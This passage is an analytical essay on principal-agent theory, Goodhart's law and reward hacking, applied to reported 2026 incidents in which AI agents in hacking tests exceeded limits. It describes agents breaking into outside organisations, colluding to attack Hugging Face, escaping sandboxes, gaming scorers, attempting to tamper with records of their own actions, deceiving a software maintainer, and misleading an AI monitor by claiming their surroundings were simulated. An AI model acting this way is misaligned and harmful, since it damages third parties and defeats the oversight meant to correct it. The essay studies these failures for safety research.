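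Hanson replied that people can object to unproven assumptions in any theory. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If models that ignore this left much of real agency problems unexplained, economists would have good reason to include it. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they consulted expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. The calculations with H partly support both sides. Whether to hire the agent follows directly from the size of H, but it is less obvious that a fixed ceiling on harm leaves the best share unchanged.

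Hanson also said that some models pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent and show no huge rents. A reader who asked for examples reported that none of the three papers Hanson linked to had this pairing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have long had terms for much of what AI researchers call scheming, an agent's secret pursuit of its own goals. This is a reason to use principal-agent theory, but it does not show that the losses will be modest.

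Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, gives examples of child monarchs deposed by their own officials in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, so Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain AI systems. A commenter objected that the cases were hand-picked and that the useful comparison is how often advisers depose child rulers versus adult ones, but nobody in the discussion had those figures.

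Carlier and Davidson think people will probably be able to enforce contracts with AI systems if those systems are about as smart as they are, or if other powerful systems help. They add that people would soon stop using AI systems if they could not enforce the contracts. But people would have to notice a breach first, and they may not notice harm that nobody measures. Hanson's rule is therefore most plausible for losses that principals eventually see, because those losses shape the contracts and institutions economists study.

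### Four ways a measure can fail

Research on Goodhart's law addresses more directly how harm grows. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

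| Effect | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a large error in the score | A basketball team picks players by height alone |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual link to the goal no longer holds | A gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit |
| Causal | The principal's own intervention breaks the link | A teacher raises the grades without teaching anything more |
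| Adversarial | An agent with other goals breaks the link | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The regressional effect occurs whenever someone picks the best-scoring of several familiar options, so it doesn't require an unforeseen action. In the simplest case, the goal still improves, but by less than the score.

An unforeseen action can trigger the extremal effect by producing an outcome outside the range the principal has observed. It can also trigger the adversarial effect. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, the agent raises his reward by changing something that influences the measure and that the principal had not observed or had assumed to be constant. He need not be malicious. The breeders in the cobra story, which may not be true, wanted the reward and did not care how many cobras there were. The mechanism is the same as in the causal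 effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant use that label for interventions by the principal.

These effects make it risky to extrapolate from weaker agents. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as language models optimise a learned score. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, and that the laws they found might not hold for models that could.

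### Errors with heavy tails

How badly a measure fails also depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error. In the contract model, U is the measured outcome y and X is the unmeasured harm h, although X, unlike h, can be negative. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as t grows. Financial returns, unlike people's heights, have heavy tails.

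Their Theorem 5 considers only options that score at least t, and lets t rise. It has four conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent.
- True value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If the sum of two such errors is huge, almost always only one of them is huge.
- True value has a much lighter tail than the error. As t grows, the chance that V exceeds t becomes smaller than the chance that X does, by a factor that grows faster than t.

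The average true value of the selected options then falls back to the average over all options, even though their scores keep rising. Selecting for a high score is then no better, on average, than choosing at random.

Suppose half of an agent's possible actions are worth 10 and the other half are worth nothing, so a random action is worth 5 on average. The error is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it has a heavy tail. The table shows the average true value of the actions that reach a given score, and how rare those actions are. The second-to-last column instead uses an exponential error with a mean of 10, and the last column uses a normal error with a standard deviation of 10.

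| Score of at least | Share of actions, heavy tail | True value, heavy tail | True value, exponential error | True value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 2 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1 in 160 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1 in 9,000 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 5.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, an action that scores 11 is almost certainly good, because a worthless one would need an error of 11. A score of 1,000 requires an error of 990 if the action is good and 1,000 if it is worthless. The larger error is almost as likely as the smaller, so the score barely distinguishes the two cases. An agent with more actions to choose from finds ones with higher scores, so greater capability moves the principal down the table, which helps her if the errors are normally distributed.

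Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although the true value falls only to its average. A designer whose rewards cost her nothing loses only the benefit of optimisation. A principal who pays a half share does much worse, since she pays 500 or more for a score of 1,000 and gets about 5 in return.

Optimisation can push true value below its average when the error depends on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case where options can be arbitrarily bad and true value falls without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options, so the highest scores come from the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give another example of dependence, in which optimisation drives true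 value to its minimum. They also show that when true value and the error both follow a bell curve and true value varies more, true value keeps rising even if the two are correlated.

Whether unmeasured harm stays bounded depends on whether the most harmful actions are also the ones that can raise the measure the most. Honest work usually has physical limits, but someone who falsifies a record can write down any number. Suppose one possible action in a million falsifies the record, scores higher than any honest work and does 1,000 units of harm.

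| Actions the agent can find | Chance that one falsifies the record | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1 million | 63% | 632 |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 1,000 |

Expected harm levels off here only because every falsification does the same damage. If harmful actions scored no better than others, the agent would choose one about one time in a million, no matter how many actions he had.

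Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty, which developers often use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original behaviour have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence. For example, suppose one original answer in a million has a mistaken score of 100,000, and a new policy gives such answers one time in a thousand. The average score rises by about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The distance d in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is about 1, as large as if the system had discarded half of its trusted behaviour, so a penalty on d discourages this policy much more than a KL penalty does.

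The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, and both seemed to have light tails, though the researchers could not search every possible text. Independent errors with light tails should not cause true quality to fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality. Capping the score removes its heavy tail, but this can create a new error if true value also has a heavy tail. For example, a trading system with a capped reward can get the same reward for a large loss as for an enormous one.

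### How failure grows with optimisation

Recent theory is more precise about when true value starts to fall. Much of it concerns best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An agent who picks the highest-paying of N actions does the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true value can change as selection becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

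Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, connect these patterns to the top of the score distribution. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1 percent about half the time, so a fault confined to that 1 percent can largely determine the result while barely affecting the score's average accuracy. They prove that, when true values lie within a fixed range and errors are independent, selection keeps improving the result with normal errors, reaches a plateau with exponential ones and eventually gains nothing with heavy-tailed ones, as the table above shows. Even normal errors can leave the result worse than a random choice if they vary most among the worst answers.

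Their results also imply that no finite test can certify what happens with a larger N. A fault in the top one-thousandth of answers has little effect until N approaches 1,000. In one simulation where the errors had only slightly heavy tails, true value was still rising at 512 answers, although in theory the gain must eventually disappear.

Gui and colleagues found few such failures among real reward models in the public data they analysed, all in coding tasks. In a separate experiment, they produced a clear failure by hiding the questions from a reward model scoring answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked when the model selected from 4 answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) adds that heavy-tailed scores need not cause a decline, because selection keeps helping if correct answers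 dominate the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes optimisation as useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

More data can make a score safer to optimise, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a score learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a limit K on the KL divergence. If the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

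σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Raising K beyond the logarithm of the data brings no further gain and risks over-optimising. To double a ceiling set by the data, the designer has to raise M to roughly its fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion, for example. The square-root-logarithmic rule fitted their experiments closely, with a large reward model standing in for human judges. But the formula limits the gain and not the loss.

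A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large the loss can be even with a good proxy. They scored 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm with a measure that underestimated how attached users become to what they have already seen. The measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction across all versions. The version that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

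Marklund and colleagues come closest to the view that harm keeps growing with capability. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence. An untrained program managing an energy grid's software could hardly get a change accepted, whereas a very capable one might reach extreme states that score well but that nobody wanted. However, they assume that the true value of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, and they define a catastrophe as a fall below a threshold within that range. The model therefore describes how an agent might reach the limit on harm, but not how large that limit is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse, since the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

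### What a usable bound would rest on

Tests can limit the probability of harm better than its size. If someone fully inspects 10,000 of the agent's possible actions, drawn at random, and finds no harmful ones, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 are harmful. If the agent then chooses among 10 actions drawn in the same way, the chance that it takes a harmful one is at most 0.3 percent. If the greatest possible harm is 1,000, the expected harm is at most 3. Gui and colleagues prove a similar bound, which also multiplies a probability by the full range of true value. That bound is infinite if the range is unlimited, so something other than testing has to limit the size of the harm.

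Physical limits apply even to actions nobody has thought of. A pump that holds 10 units of insulin cannot deliver 11, whatever its software does. The principal still has to work out the worst that 10 units could do and consider every channel open to the agent. An agent with $500 in an account cannot spend more than that from it, but if he can also send email, he might promise someone $50,000.

Reversing an agent's actions can limit harm that has already happened. If a company backs up its files every night to a place the agent cannot reach, and the agent deletes the originals, the company loses at most a day's work and the expense of restoring the files. This works only if someone notices the deletion before newer backups replace the good ones. Backups don't help if the agent publishes the files, because nobody can make them secret again.

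Insurance limits the principal's own loss without reducing the harm. Suppose the possible harm in the running example is 30, and for a premium of 3 she can buy a policy that pays for up to 20 of it. Her guarantee rises from 25 − 30 = −5 to 25 − 3 − 10 = 12. But the insurer pays only for harm that somebody eventually discovers and proves, so insurance suits damage that is discovered too late to deduct from the agent's pay. The insurer also has to estimate the risk, and most policies have a maximum payment, so if the harm is unlimited, someone still faces an unlimited loss.

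Restricting the agent's access lowers H itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results, though a designer would have to find that amount. Economists have also studied how best to restrict an agent's choices without using pay as an incentive. Carlier and Davidson point out that these economists assume the restrictions hold and don't examine whether a capable agent could get around them. If an agent can raise his measured outcome by getting around them, the incentive that makes him useful also gives him a reason to try.

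## What AI agents do when only part of the outcome is scored

In 2026 AI agents got around restrictions in several tests of their hacking skills. In most of these tests, an agent succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target computer. Its score did not depend on what it did to anyone else's computers. In the contract model, retrieving the flag was the measured outcome, and any damage to outsiders was unmeasured harm.

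### The incidents of 2026

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and was told it would fail if it used any other method. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into that way, which was unintended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained access to private records. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them.

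In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its hacking tests. Each Claude model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all scanners run by security companies, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database.
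- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target had shut down.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It later broke into a stranger's machine.

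The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own testing on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models with internet access and some safety filters off. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in 19 instances, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

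| Tester | What counted towards the score | Harm outside the score | Had the designers foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The flag | Intrusion into Hugging Face and exposure of private data | They had seen related behaviour, but not this attack |
| Anthropic | The flag | Break-ins at outside organisations, copied and deleted user data | They knew of milder recklessness |
| AISI | Success at hacking tasks | An attempted attack on a software project and deception of its maintainer | Not to this extent |

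None of these actions was entirely new. OpenAI reports that its agents had used the same internal software to communicate in May, and that in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Anthropic had described reckless behaviour in earlier models, but it had never tested them on an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had not anticipated the severity of what its agents did. The institute had also not been sure that a model with alignment training needed an explicit instruction not to manipulate people. As with the teachers who cheated in Chicago, some people knew about this kind of misconduct, but the tests did not account for it.

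### Stating a limit

The ExploitGym agents knew the limit and exceeded it. In a sample of transcripts, METR found no agent that considered the attack part of its task, and many noted in their reasoning that it was not. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. One agent refused to take part. Another, which had found the stolen credentials that made the attack possible, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered the plan manipulative. No agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

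Anthropic tested the effect of limits more directly by replaying its incidents. The researchers restarted a model partway through the original record, changed some of the text and observed what it did next. In one experiment, they added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came right before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. That fell to 55 percent with one turn in between and 40 percent with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original session ran to almost 1,900 actions, so a limit stated only at the start might have had little effect by the end.

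Prohibitions made Opus 4.7 less likely to act against the company's site, but evidence that the company was real had little effect. The model acted against the site in about 69 percent of unedited replays, and in about 67 percent when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to 23 percent when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in most of those cases the model only read pages. It fell to zero with a direct prohibition from the operator.

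Mythos 5 could also recognise real systems without changing what it did. When the researchers showed it pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time, it judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. At one point in the replays, it said the target might be real about 11 percent of the time, rising to 88 percent when the evidence was stronger, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time in both cases. Only a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

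In these replays, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Its answer was yes or possibly in 17 percent of replays with stronger evidence that the internet was real, and in 3 percent of those with evidence that the internet was simulated, but the model behaved much the same in both. In another experiment, it acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when the researchers told it that its operators would not read the answer. A model can therefore recognise a possible harm and still give it almost no weight in its actions. The principal's guarantee in the calculation for the fourth view depends on that weight, γ, and a model's answers are a poor way to estimate it.

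General instructions not to cheat have helped in some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results that Anthropic published, gives the following rates of cheating on impossible tasks.

| Model and task | No instruction against cheating | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
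| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction lowered the rate in three cases and raised it in one. The newer model, Mythos Preview, responded more strongly.

### Enforcing a limit

The third view relies on restrictions that hold whatever the agent is trying to do. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be closed, but its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Isolation lowers H, the ceiling on harm, only while the agent can't find a way out.

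Anthropic also checked whether safeguards from its commercial products would have stopped the first three incidents. Filters that block hacking would have stopped all of them, but would also have blocked the legitimate exercises from the start. A second safeguard, which evaluates each proposed action separately, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise. The same kind of action was permitted against one machine and harmful against another, which makes it difficult to describe permitted actions in general terms.

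### Better scoring can redirect the cheating

On the first view, the remedy is a better score. The ExploitGym agents show how AI agents may respond when they expect better scoring. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting these flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second AI model would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

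They therefore tried to make their work look legitimate. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in small tests. Others tried to replace the target programs with easier ones or to find out how the scorer worked, and these efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wang and Huang had conjectured that capable agents would start making their work harder to evaluate, and these agents tried to.

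The agents already had the flag, so they might have done less damage if they had believed that only the flag counted, but nobody ran that comparison. They might also have given up if they had faced a check they had no hope of passing by deception, so the episode is not evidence against careful scoring in general. But a principal who adds a check has to consider what an agent could do to defeat it.

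Checks on harm can fail in a similar way. When Anthropic ran an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and kept only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Reading an agent's reasoning can also help detection. With the research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not itself noticed and described the harm.

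Government testers have found cheating in ordinary evaluations too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched records of its own evaluations and found agents that had come across solutions to their tasks or had gamed the automatic grader. In its evaluations, AISI counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. This definition can cover an unforeseen action if it falls outside the scope, but it doesn't cover harm that an agent does while following all the rules. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

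### Tasks with no honest solution

Many of the agents in these incidents had no permitted way to succeed. Besides the impossible ExploitGym programs, AISI's tasks had no apparent solution because of a configuration error, and two of Anthropic's models had lost access to their targets. In the contract model, an agent given such a task has no productive known action. U₀, the most it can earn honestly, falls to zero, so even a small chance of scoring by other means looks attractive.

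Anthropic's replays suggest that letting an agent give up without penalty is a partial remedy, and that it works best before the agent has committed to another plan. The researchers told the research model that it could end a task without penalty if it believed the task was impossible and gave a valid reason. When they restarted it from the point where it had found that its target was shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. When they restarted it from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of replays.

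This result supports the suggestion by Baum and colleagues that developers should reward an honest report that a task is impossible. It is also the closest any of these tests came to the weaker incentive that the second view proposes. None of the tests varied only how strongly the agents had learned to pursue a score, so they cannot show how much harm a weaker incentive would prevent.

### Whether newer models do less harm

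After the incidents, Anthropic simulated the situations and tested eight of its models in them. In one simulation, a hacking exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. Over 150 runs, the researchers counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another, models had programming tasks that they could complete only by trying to leave a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system.

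| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models tried to leave the sandbox much less often than earlier ones. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

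The absolute rates may be too high because the AI system that ran these tests tried to provoke misconduct. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only in runs where they correctly said that their surroundings were simulated. A model that behaves worse in simulations than in reality is less dangerous than these figures suggest, but Mythos 5 had wrongly judged that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise when they are being evaluated and behave better.

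Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, but Mythos 5.1 did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5. So more capable models do not always misbehave more often, though their misbehavior can usually do more damage.

A single incident is weak evidence of progress. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July remark that only the most recent of the models involved had recognised a real target and stopped without being told. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from this. When its researchers later restarted that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten turns in only 5.5 percent of replays.

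### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

An agent that learns to exploit one faulty score may also become more willing to break rules elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic took a model that had not yet had any safety training, gave it hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it in real programming environments that rewarded cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that when the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

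When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misconduct. The same reward for the same behaviour therefore had different effects depending on whether the model had learned that the behaviour was allowed.

Anthropic later trained a larger model in 80 environments that the company knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of pursuing reward beyond the task at hand. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had learned to exploit faulty scores attacked in 38 percent of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models never attacked.

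These results favour removing faulty scores from training, which is a form of better measurement. Developers can also train models to respect limits. Anthropic built environments in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. The researchers measured the effect on what they call biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way around a rule or explains away inconvenient evidence. A grader scored its severity from 1 (best) to 10. Midway through training, Mythos 5 averaged 5.2. A version that continued with more of these environments ended at 2.8, while the released version ended at 4.1.

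Anthropic had left such environments out of the released version because it suspected they made the model lazy. Staff also found that version much easier to use, and the safety tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake. Like the principal in the contract model, it could easily observe how useful the AI was but could not see most of the harm.

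### Agents that do not simply maximise a score

Carroll's agent knows its contract and takes whichever action pays it best. Trained models fit this description only in part. In 42 percent of the training episodes where Anthropic found biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model's reasoning included the argument that the tests would not check what it was about to do. An agent that maximised only its score would reason the same way. But such reasoning did not become more common during training, so the rewards do not seem to have consistently encouraged it.

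Mythos 5's response to reminders is also hard to reconcile with a fixed objective, because an agent that maximised one thing throughout would treat the same rule the same way three turns later. The ExploitGym agents fit the theory better because they responded to how they thought they would be scored, but they were wrong about the contract.

Some of those agents also gave up their own chances of success to help others, by running risky experiments that could end their own work but would show the rest how the scorer operated. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to sacrifice itself when others urged it to. It noted that this would forfeit its chance of success, but judged that chance to be close to zero already. Another abandoned an experiment because it put the risk to its own task at more than 10 percent and the possible benefit at less than 5 percent. A researcher told METR that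 the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their willingness to help.

In the contract model, a wish to help other agents works like a private benefit. An agent with this wish can accept less than U₀ in pay, and if it is willing to give up its entire expected reward, the contract no longer guarantees any output. A principal who employs many agents therefore cannot work out her guarantee by considering each agent separately.

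Training texts can also change a model's behaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary experiments in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed cheating by Claude but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the texts. This gives some support to the hope, in the fourth view, of teaching norms through documents, but it also means that a principal cannot predict an agent's behaviour from its score alone.

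### How far the observed rates can be trusted

Incidents become known only if somebody looks for them. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The fourth incident turned up in transcripts that the automated search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

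METR focused on one week of the OpenAI incident and could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the attack. The records were far too extensive for people to read, so its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model made up most of the remaining 5 percent of attackers, and it sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Such logs would make it easier to estimate how often incidents happen, which a list of the most striking cases cannot show.

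The measured rate of harm also depends heavily on the situation. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of runs in a simulation that Anthropic designed to provoke such harm, while the July review found harm in 1 run in 23,500 across many models and tasks. A principal can't apply either figure to her own work without knowing how often her agents will face an impossible task or an unclear limit. Anthropic built the simulation after the incidents, so it covers a kind of failure that its designers already knew about.

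Even a perfect record in a relevant test would not establish a worst-case guarantee, because the guarantee must also cover actions that no test has prompted the agent to take.
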